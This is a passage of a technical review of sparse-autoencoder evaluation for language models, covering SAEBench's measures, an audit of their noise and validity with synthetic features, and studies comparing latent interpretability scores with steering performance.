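If the latent for "short" contributes 0.6 and the main latent 0.3, absorption is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Absorption is 0 for a token whose main latents account for the whole letter signal. SAEBench reports 1 minus the average absorption, so higher is better. By default, it sets no minimum size for the other latents' contributions, so small chance overlaps also count.

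A training fault can distort this measure. In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training method, the ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They think the earlier ReLU SAEs had scored well because many of their latents were dead. An SAE with few live latents presumably has fewer narrow latents that can fire in place of general ones.

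### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether researchers can change one fact in a model without changing related facts. For example, they may try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

Karvonen and colleagues run the SAE on "Paris" and "Tokyo" and copy some of Tokyo's activation values to Paris, using a trained mask to choose which latents to copy. They decode the result, put it back into the model, and check how the model completes sentences about Paris. The RAVEL score averages how often the intended fact changes (cause) and how often the other facts stay the same (isolation). If the country changes to Japan in 70% of cases and the language stays French in 80%, the score is 0.75.

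The test covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birthplace, field and gender of Nobel laureates. A supervised method that learns its own directions scored 0.87, a rough upper limit.

### Removing a concept from a classifier

Karvonen and colleagues introduced SCR and TPP because they thought steering was too easy a test. Steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when many others also carry the concept. Setting latents to zero removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found all the latents that carry it.

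SCR starts with a biased classifier. Suppose researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training set is male and every nurse is female. The classifier will probably use gender as well as profession. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues had shown that a person can repair such a classifier by finding the latents for gender and removing them. SCR automates this repair:

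1. Train a probe to recognise gender, and find the n latents that contribute most to its output.
2. Set those latents to zero and leave everything else in the activation unchanged.
3. Test the biased classifier on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

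If accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, and an unbiased classifier reaches 90%, SCR is 12/30 = 0.4.

TPP does not require a biased dataset. Researchers train one probe per class, remove the latents that matter most to one probe, and measure how much accuracy each probe loses. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with product reviews, where probes for books, electronics and home supplies have accuracies of 85%, 75% and 80%. Suppose removing the latents for books lowers these to 60%, 73% and 79%. The books probe loses 25 points and the others lose 1.5 on average, so TPP for books is 23.5 points, or 0.235. The final score is the average over all classes.

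### Unlearning

The unlearning measure tests whether changing latents can remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Karvonen and colleagues select latents that fire often on biology papers and rarely on Wikipedia, and set them to a negative value whenever they fire. They then give the model multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and about unrelated subjects such as geography and US history.

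SAEBench tries several settings for each SAE and keeps only those that leave accuracy on the unrelated subjects above 99%. The score comes from whichever of these has the lowest biology accuracy. A setting that left accuracy at 80% in biology and 99.5% in the other subjects would count, but one that left it at 40% and 95% would not.

Gemma 2 2B performed well enough for this test on only one of the available question sets. The public Gemma Scope SAEs also scored close to zero at the deepest layers tested, regardless of width. The measure therefore depends heavily on the model and layer.

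### The lead of Matryoshka SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, probing, SCR and TPP. These results are for the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, in the usual range of L0. Matryoshka SAEs led by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. Their lead in probing was less clear, because ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest single-latent scores. Matryoshka SAEs did worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on reconstruction.

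The Matryoshka design could plausibly reduce absorption, because each nested set of latents must reconstruct the input on its own. If a small set contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short", the "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short".

The designs also responded differently to width. Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell for most of the others. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause. SCR still fell with width for most designs when they removed more latents, which suggests that the decline was not only due to a fixed number of latents being a smaller share of a wide SAE.

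On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no such advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. They also warn that some of their measures are noisy, and that combining all eight into one score would require arbitrary weights.

### Repeated runs on one SAE

Chanin began the audit by running each measure five times on the same SAE, a public one from Gemma Scope with about 65,000 latents. Only the seed changed, so any difference between runs was noise in the measure. Chanin also included a newer probing measure that the SAEBench team had added after publication. It uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues.

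| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Original probe, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The right-hand column is for a researcher who runs a measure once on each of two SAEs. If one run has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation s√2. With s estimated from only five runs, the 95% limit comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and is 2.78 of these standard deviations. For TPP,

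2.78 × √2 × 0.021 = 3.93 × 0.021 = 0.083

Two SAEs must therefore differ by almost as much as the average TPP score for a single comparison to be informative. With 20 latents removed, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues used for their main results, the smallest reliable difference was about 0.063, which is larger than the average TPP score of 0.045. Running the measure five times on each SAE lowers the multiplier from 3.93 to about 1.46, and the smallest reliable difference with 50 latents removed drops to about 0.03.

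SCR was noisy too. With 20 latents removed, this SAE scored 0.263, and the smallest reliable difference was about 0.03. The 30% lead of Matryoshka SAEs would be about 0.08 over such a score, which is too large for this noise to explain.

The RAVEL score, which averages cause and isolation, had a standard deviation of only 0.001, although those of cause and isolation were 0.019 and 0.018. If the two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. One must therefore have risen almost exactly as the other fell, presumably because some trained masks copied more latents than others. A researcher who reports only cause or only isolation will therefore get a more variable score.

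The automated score was steady because it averages over 1,000 latents, so its steadiness is consistent with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that scores for individual latents are mostly noise.

These limits apply to comparisons between two particular SAEs. To show that one design is better than another, researchers must also allow for differences between SAEs of the same design trained with different seeds.

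### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next tested whether the measures could distinguish between SAEs. The audit scored four SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with 50 and 100 active latents) at 28 points during training on 1.5 billion tokens. For each measure, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the size of the random jumps between neighbouring measurements. At a ratio of 1, the differences between SAEs are no larger than the random jumps.

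| Measure | Ratio | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 | Improves |
| Probe on 113 datasets | 5.4–6.6 | Improves |
| Original probe | 2.8–4.2 | Improves |
| RAVEL | 2.6 | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | Improves |
| SCR | 1.5–3.9 | Falls for all four SAEs with 50 or more latents removed |
| TPP | 1.1–3.9 | Rises with up to 10 latents removed, falls with 50 or more |

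SCR also fell at its standard setting of 10 latents for both BatchTopK SAEs. For the SAE with 50 active latents, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period measured, roughly three times the smallest reliable difference.

Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a clear sign of a bad measure, which assumes that longer training produces a better SAE. But training optimizes for reconstruction and sparsity, and the pressure for sparsity also encourages absorption, so an SAE could become worse at separating concepts as it trains. The rise in probing and RAVEL scores makes this less likely, but the decline in SCR and TPP scores alone does not prove that those measures are wrong.

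### Four similar SAEs

Researchers usually compare small variations on a design, so Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sets the training used at each step, from one to four. Chanin trained each version with three seeds on 300 million tokens, then split the variation in every score into differences between versions, differences between seeds, and changes during a training run.

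Only seven of 34 scores separated the versions clearly, meaning that the version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in the score. Noise alone would reach this level less than once in 1,000 times. The seven were three measures of reconstruction, the share of latents that are alive, the 113-dataset probe with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. Several of these measure nearly the same thing, so there are fewer than seven independent successes.

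For the original probe with one latent, the version accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. A researcher who trained each version once would mostly be comparing seeds. For SCR with 10 latents removed, the version accounted for 9% and the seed for 45%, and a different version scored best with each of the three seeds. That pattern is weak evidence by itself, since it would occur 38% of the time if the winners were random.

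The measure may have found no difference between the four versions because it is insensitive, or because they were about equally good at keeping concepts separate. If they were about equally good, even a perfect measure would have failed to tell them apart. This experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

Chanin also checked whether different measures ranked the SAEs in the same order. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Among the similar SAEs, even the rankings from the original probe with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. A single value like this is weak evidence, because with only four SAEs the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.58. But the average of 0.08 over 17 measures is close to the 0 expected from unrelated rankings. When SAEs are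 similar, the choice of measure therefore largely determines which one looks best.

### A model with known features

A measure can be consistent and discriminating but still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested validity using artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built earlier in 2026.

The artificial model has 16,384 features, each with a known direction in a 768-dimensional space. About 34 features are active at a time, and some are active far more often than others. Two-thirds of all the features belong to 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and no two children of the same parent can be active together, as an animal may be a dog or a bird but not both. The model produces an activation vector by picking the active features, giving each a strength, and adding up their directions.

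Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these vectors, covering five designs at seven levels of L0. Chanin deliberately gave each SAE fewer latents (4,096) than there were features, because real SAEs probably also have too few latents for everything a language model represents. Chanin assumed that each SAE would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

The main measure of true quality was feature recovery, the average cosine similarity between decoder directions and the true directions matched to them. Chanin then built artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tasks. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. The combinations represent concepts that a model may store in several parts, such as the letter L, which can be capital or lowercase. The table shows how well each measure's ranking matched the ranking by feature recovery.

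| Measure | Latents used | Rank correlations with feature recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations of features | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 |
| TPP, common features | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for these SAEs | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.42 / 0.75 / 0.71 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

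Probing did best and also passed a control test, in which its correlations were only 0.01 to 0.23 for single features that the SAEs were too narrow to learn. However, it cannot separate good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, probing identified single common features with more than 99% accuracy on nearly every SAE, although feature recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP scores were unrelated to feature recovery at the standard setting of 10 latents. At every setting, they tracked quality better on features that the SAEs should not have learned than on features they should have learned. SCR worked fairly well with 10 latents removed, but with 500 removed, better SAEs tended to score worse.

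Chanin computed a second true measure, an F1 score for whether each latent fires when its matching feature is active, and counted a benchmark as valid if it tracked either feature recovery or the F1 score. As more latents fire, feature recovery tends to stay level or rise, while the F1 score usually falls. TPP correlated negatively with the F1 score at every setting, from −0.69 to −0.49.

### How a perfect SAE can get a low SCR score

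Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand. Its 4,096 decoder directions were the true directions of the most common features, and its activation values were exactly right. At the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs had higher SCR scores than this one.

A simple calculation suggests one possible cause. SCR sets latents to zero but does not readjust the classifier afterwards. Suppose a biased classifier adds 1 if the target concept is present and 2 if the spurious one is, subtracts 1.5, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. In the biased training data, the two concepts are always present or absent together, so the totals are 1.5 and −1.5 and the classifier makes no mistakes. On balanced data, it does worse:

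| Concepts present | Correct answer | Total before removal | Spurious concept half removed | Spurious concept fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Target only | Yes | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Spurious only | No | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither | No | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 75% | 50% |

If an unbiased classifier is always right, removing half of the spurious concept gives an SCR of 0.5 and removing all of it gives 0. After full removal, the classifier no longer uses the spurious concept, but it always predicts "no" because its offset is still set for both concepts. A perfect SAE, which removes the whole concept, therefore scores lower than an SAE that spreads the concept over many latents and removes only part of it.

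The fixed number of latents may also matter. If the spurious concept is a single feature, the test needs to remove only one latent from a perfect SAE, but it removes ten. The other nine belong to features that tend to occur with the spurious one, and removing them could damage the classifier. Both effects should grow as more latents are removed, which fits the change from a positive to a negative correlation. They might also explain why SCR can fall during training, if a better-trained SAE concentrates the concept in fewer latents. The calculation does not show how much either effect contributed to the audit's results.

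### Which of SAEBench's conclusions survive

| Conclusion of Karvonen and colleagues | Measures behind it | Standing after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Good reconstruction does not guarantee good scores elsewhere | Most of the eight | Holds, and artificial data supports it |
| Matryoshka SAEs are best at detecting and separating concepts | Absorption, RAVEL, probing, SCR, TPP | Holds in part, without SCR and TPP |
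| Most designs separate concepts less well as they get wider | Absorption, SCR, TPP | Rests on absorption, which Chanin did not audit |
| Wider SAEs are easier to interpret | Automated interpretability | The measure is steady, but nobody has checked it against known features |
| Separating concepts works best with an L0 above 400 | RAVEL, TPP | Rests on RAVEL |

Matryoshka SAEs had the highest feature recovery and F1 scores in *SynthSAEBench*, despite poor explained variance, so the case for them no longer depends on SAEBench alone. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs used the overlaps to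 improve reconstruction, and their explained variance rose while their feature recovery fell.

However, the artificial model may favour Matryoshka SAEs, because most of its features form hierarchies and the Matryoshka design exists to separate general concepts from specific ones. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead with deeper hierarchies and with different feature frequencies, but a language model may contain much less of this structure. When feature strengths varied widely, standard SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best feature recovery. Even the best Matryoshka SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for ordinary probes trained on the same activations.

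Such rankings also depend on which designs are included. Jin and colleagues report that their new training penalty gives the lowest absorption among SAEs that reconstruct well. They leave Matryoshka SAEs out of this comparison because those reconstruct less well, but a reader who cares more about absorption than reconstruction would want them included.

Some researchers still use SCR and TPP, the two measures that Chanin rejected. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which appeared about six months after the audit, computes both while removing between 2 and 100 latents.

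### What the audit could not test

Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL against the known artificial features. Those features have no meaning for a language model to describe, and RAVEL requires a real model whose answers can change. Both measures were fairly steady over repeated runs, but they may be measuring something other than quality. Probing avoids this problem only to the extent that the artificial features resemble real ones. Each artificial feature is a straight direction, for example, so the test does not cover curved concepts such as the days of the week.

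The audit left out absorption, which tests for one specific fault, and unlearning, which requires a chat model. Omitting absorption matters more because its scores support two of the conclusions in the table.

The tests of discrimination used only Gemma 2 2B. The longer training runs had one seed each, and the shorter ones had three per version, the minimum for separating the sources of variation. Chanin also repeated the validity test on three altered versions of the artificial model, where the correlation between SCR and feature recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin considers this range too wide to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each version had only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the small samples may explain much of the range.

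### Similar scores from different latents

A later study shows why the measures need to distinguish between SAEs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens and scored them with SAEBench. Reconstruction was nearly as good with 25 million tokens as with 500 million. Scores for SCR, TPP, absorption, RAVEL and unlearning did not improve steadily with more data, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher.

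Some measures also improved while others got worse. Between 5 million and 500 million tokens, the original probe's accuracy for one ReLU SAE rose from 0.756 to 0.805, while the SAE's RAVEL score fell from 0.657 to 0.641. Both changes exceed the smallest reliable differences in Chanin's audit, although those limits come from a different SAE. When Ghosh and colleagues chose training activations that were as different from one another as possible, automated interpretability was higher than with random choices in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse.

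The latents kept changing as the training data increased. Ghosh and colleagues matched latents to those of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same 0.7 rule as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share with a match was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%. Some of the mismatch is expected because latents also change with the seed. Ghosh and colleagues did not report how much their SAEs differ between seeds, so it is unclear how close 29% or 47% is to the highest possible value.

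They conclude that researchers who only need good scores can often train SAEs on far less data. But Chanin's audit suggests that SAEs trained on little data may be worse in ways that SCR and TPP, at least, cannot detect.

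## Interpretability scores against steering performance

A comparison of 90 SAEs found only a weak link between how easily latents can be interpreted and how well they work for steering. Researchers often assume that easily interpreted latents will be good for steering, since steering with a latent that represents the concept in its description might make the model write about that concept.

### Adding a decoder direction

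To steer with a latent, researchers add a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activation vector while the model writes:

x_steered = x + α × m × d

Here d is the decoder direction, which has length 1; m is the latent's highest recorded activation; and α is the steering factor, which the researcher chooses. Take latent 4 of the toy SAE, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and suppose its highest activation is 5. A steering factor of 0.4 adds 0.4 × 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0), so the activation (2.3, 1.6, 0.2) becomes (3.5, 3.2, 0.2). The later layers then receive the changed vector.

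The steering factor has to be neither too low nor too high. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, had a Gemma 2 model continue the words "She saw" while they strengthened a latent for hair. With a low factor, the model wrote the same sentence about a woman in the distance as with an unrelated latent. With a factor in between, it described a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. With a high factor, it kept repeating "hair".

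### The AxBench score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a benchmark that penalises both kinds of failure. A language model rates each steered text 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I), and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. In an example from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a model was asked to translate "good evening" into French. Steered with a latent for alcohol, it answered correctly, then advised the reader to drink responsibly. The ratings were 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Steered with a latent for China, the model recommended sights in Beijing to someone who had asked about Montgomery, Alabama. The ratings were 2 for concept,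 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 0.

Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they used 500 Neuronpedia descriptions of Gemma Scope latents as target concepts. They used each method to steer the model towards each concept on ten instructions. For methods with a steering factor, they chose the factor on five of the instructions and measured the score on the other five.

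For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept. Difference-in-means, a simpler way to find a direction, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
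| LoRA, a light form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, using the latent with that description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An average of 0.165 means that most texts failed on at least one rating. If every text that passed all the ratings had scored 1.5, only 11% of the texts would have passed. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, so the weakness of SAEs is not a general limit of steering with a single direction.

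The test puts SAEs at a disadvantage when Neuronpedia's description is wrong. The supervised methods learn from texts written to fit the description, while the SAE must use a latent that may represent something else. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the result. When they used labelled texts to find a latent that detected the concept better, AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

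### What activates a latent and what it causes

The linear probe is the clearest case of a direction that detects a concept well and steers badly. To see how this can happen, suppose a concept of strength c adds c × (1, 0) to the activation, and an unrelated variable of strength n adds n × (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly, because its dot product with the activation is (c + n) − n = c. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises the concept by 2 and lowers the unrelated variable by 1. The right direction for steering is (1, 0), even though it detects the concept less well.

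An SAE has separate weights for detecting a concept (the encoder) and for steering (the decoder direction). Later layers can change the effect of even a good decoder direction on the output.

Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately. They began with the 20 output tokens that a latent's decoder direction most promotes. A latent's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral words "In my experience," and strengthened the latent. They then took the listed token with the highest rank among the model's predictions for the next word and computed

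(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in this quantity over its value without steering.

The latent for hair had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Another latent fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When Arad and colleagues strengthened it enough to have an effect, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A rater would correctly call this latent clear, but it is useless for making a model write "primary".

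Few of the latents sampled from Gemma 2 2B and 9B had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the early layers and high output scores of the late ones, while latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
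|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original scores. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, the filter raised scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Much of the remaining improvement appeared when they repeated the test without the filter, which they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered scores also exclude concepts whose latents fail the filter, whereas the LoRA scores cover all the concepts. The comparison with LoRA therefore unfairly favors SAEs, but the filter clearly finds latents that steer better.

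### Ninety SAEs

The results above concern individual latents. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs with higher average interpretability also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on one middle layer of its model.

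They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score, averaged over 100 random latents per SAE. For steering, they applied the AxBench procedure to the same 100 latents, using each latent's description as the target concept.

To compare the two scores, they used Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. Ignoring ties,

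τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 on average if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. The share of pairs that the two rankings order the same way is (1 + tau)/2. Wang and colleagues found a tau of 0.298, so the two scores ranked about 65% of the 4,005 pairs the same way, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. The 95% confidence interval for tau is 0.16 to 0.42, which corresponds to 58% to 71% of pairs.

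The link varied with L0 and design:

| SAEs compared | Number | Tau | 95% interval | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.42 | 65% |
| L0 near 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 77% |
| L0 near 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 68% |
| L0 near 160 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 59% |
| L0 near 320 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 59% |
| L0 near 520 | 15 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | 39% |
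| L0 near 820 | 15 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 48% |
| Gated, all levels of L0 | 18 | −0.20 | −0.55 to 0.19 | 40% |

For the other four designs, tau was between 0.32 and 0.42. The negative values for Gated SAEs and at high L0 all have intervals that include zero, so they are not good evidence that interpretable SAEs steer worse. The decline in tau from the sparsest SAEs to the densest is more convincing, but each sparsity level has only 15 SAEs.

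### Reasons to doubt the 65%

Part of the agreement may arise because both scores use the same descriptions, so a bad description can lower both. For example, the description "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts" is too vague to help the interpretability judge much or to give the steered model a definite target. An SAE with better descriptions would tend to score higher on both measures even if its latents were no better.

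Sparsity could also affect both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar L0, the average tau fell to 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Differences between language models do not seem to explain the link, since the average tau within a single model was 0.33.

Random noise has the opposite effect and makes a real link look weaker. Suppose one steered text in ten scores 1.5 and the rest score 0. The average is then 0.15, which is typical of these SAEs, and the standard deviation is 0.45. Each SAE's score comes from 500 texts (100 latents with five instructions each), so its standard error is at least 0.45/√500 ≈ 0.02. On Gemma 2 2B, the average scores of the five designs ranged only from 0.117 to 0.142. Many pairs of SAEs probably differ by less than the noise, which makes their order close to random.

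Because these effects act in opposite directions, the true link could be weaker or stronger than 0.298. The result still shows that this interpretability score is a poor guide for choosing an SAE for steering, since about one choice in three would be wrong.

### Selecting latents by their effect on the next token

Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with no useful effect on the output were hiding a stronger link. They therefore selected latents by how much each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. They gave the model a neutral opening, strengthened one latent, and compared the probability p of the most likely next token before and after:

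change = −log p(after) + log p(before)

If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the change is −log 4, or about −1.39. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the change is +1.39. Latents with large changes in either direction are candidates for steering. Unlike the output score of Arad and colleagues, this measure does not depend on which token becomes more likely, so a latent that raised the probability of an irrelevant word to nearly 1 would also be a candidate.

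The average steering scores rose on all three models:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but this figure is a difference in percentage points, averaged over three models. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, selecting by their criterion raised the steering score by 146% compared with no selection, while selecting by the output score raised it by 75%, a difference of 71 points. Measured directly against the output score, the gains on the three models are 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. Their criterion did worse than the output score in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. For Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, the steering score was 0.143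 with their criterion and 0.389 with the output score.

The selection method probably inflates the gains over unselected latents. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several sets of latents with large changes, measured how well each set steered, and kept the best. Suppose one latent in ten has a steering score of 1.5 and the others score 0. A random latent then averages 0.15, but the better of two random latents averages 0.285, because there is a 19% chance that at least one works. The average score would nearly double even if large changes carried no information about steering.

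### Why the correlation disappeared

After selection, tau fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22, which is consistent with no link between the two scores. They ranked about 54% of pairs the same way. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and steering agree least among the latents that steer best.

Their analysis does not establish this. After selection, the steering score covers only the chosen latents, but the interpretability score is still the average over the SAE's original 100. The analysis therefore tests whether an SAE whose latents are more interpretable on average also has selected latents that steer better. Testing whether the best steering latents are themselves interpretable would require comparing the two scores for each latent.

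Selection also adds noise, because a score from ten latents has a standard error about three times that of a score from 100. This noise alone would push tau towards zero. For TopK SAEs, tau was higher after selection, at 0.47, although with only 18 SAEs its interval runs from 0.08 to 0.80.

An earlier version, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reported a tau of −0.07 between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain from selection. A negative value is unsurprising because SAEs that already steer well have less room for a large percentage gain, and they also tended to be more interpretable.

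Both scores could be accurate even if the true correlation between them were zero, because the automated score concerns what activates a latent and the steering score concerns what the latent causes. The latent for "primary", for example, would get a high automated score and a low steering score.

### Effects that change with the context

The effect of a latent can also vary from one text to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), using three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. The changes for a single latent rarely all pointed in the same direction, as they would if the latent had one fixed effect.

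They explain the variation by distinguishing two roles for latents. Some carry information that stays the same across contexts, such as the country a city belongs to, while others support an operation whose result depends on the context. In one of their tasks, the model sees a sequence of random words followed by the start of the same sequence, and must supply the word that came next the first time. A latent that helps with this copying promotes "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in the next. Such a latent can be important to the model and have an accurate description, such as "repeated sequences", but there is no fixed concept to steer towards.

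The latents for facts had more orderly effects, but these effects usually spread over several directions. There is less evidence for the other group, because Hoang and colleagues found only 4 to 78 such latents per SAE for each task. They also removed latents, whereas steering usually strengthens them far beyond their normal values.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, also found a mismatch when they strengthened latents. Some latents had disclaimers about being an AI as their top passages, but strengthening these latents instead gave Qwen3 1.7B a contemplative voice and made Gemma 2 2B write as "we". Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering can also be weak because a single latent covers only part of a curved concept.

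### Human labels in place of automatic ones

Wang and colleagues make claims only about automated scores, so their study does not show how human ratings relate to steering. That relation could be different, because some human ratings take into account a latent's effects on the model's output. Raters using Bricken and colleagues' rubric, for instance, could give up to 3 of the 14 points for how well the promoted output tokens fitted the interpretation.

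Jørgensen and Hansen come closer to a test with human judgements by replacing automatic descriptions with tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, had given their own posts. They looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag, using a version of the F1 score that heavily penalises activations on posts without it. For each site and layer, they kept the 50 best matches that met a minimum output score and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B.

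On several sites, the AxBench scores were about as high as those Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, though lower than those for prompting. However, the LoRA scores are for different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, and their tags, such as "baseball", are simpler than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions. Prompting also scored higher with the tags, which suggests that these concepts were easier.

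Jørgensen and Hansen avoided this problem in a second comparison, where they went back to Neuronpedia's descriptions for both their selected latents and a random sample. The selected latents still steered better, even when the selection ignored the output score. Latents that closely match a human label therefore seem to steer better than average. This is evidence for a link between interpretability and steering at the level of single latents, which Wang and colleagues did not examine.

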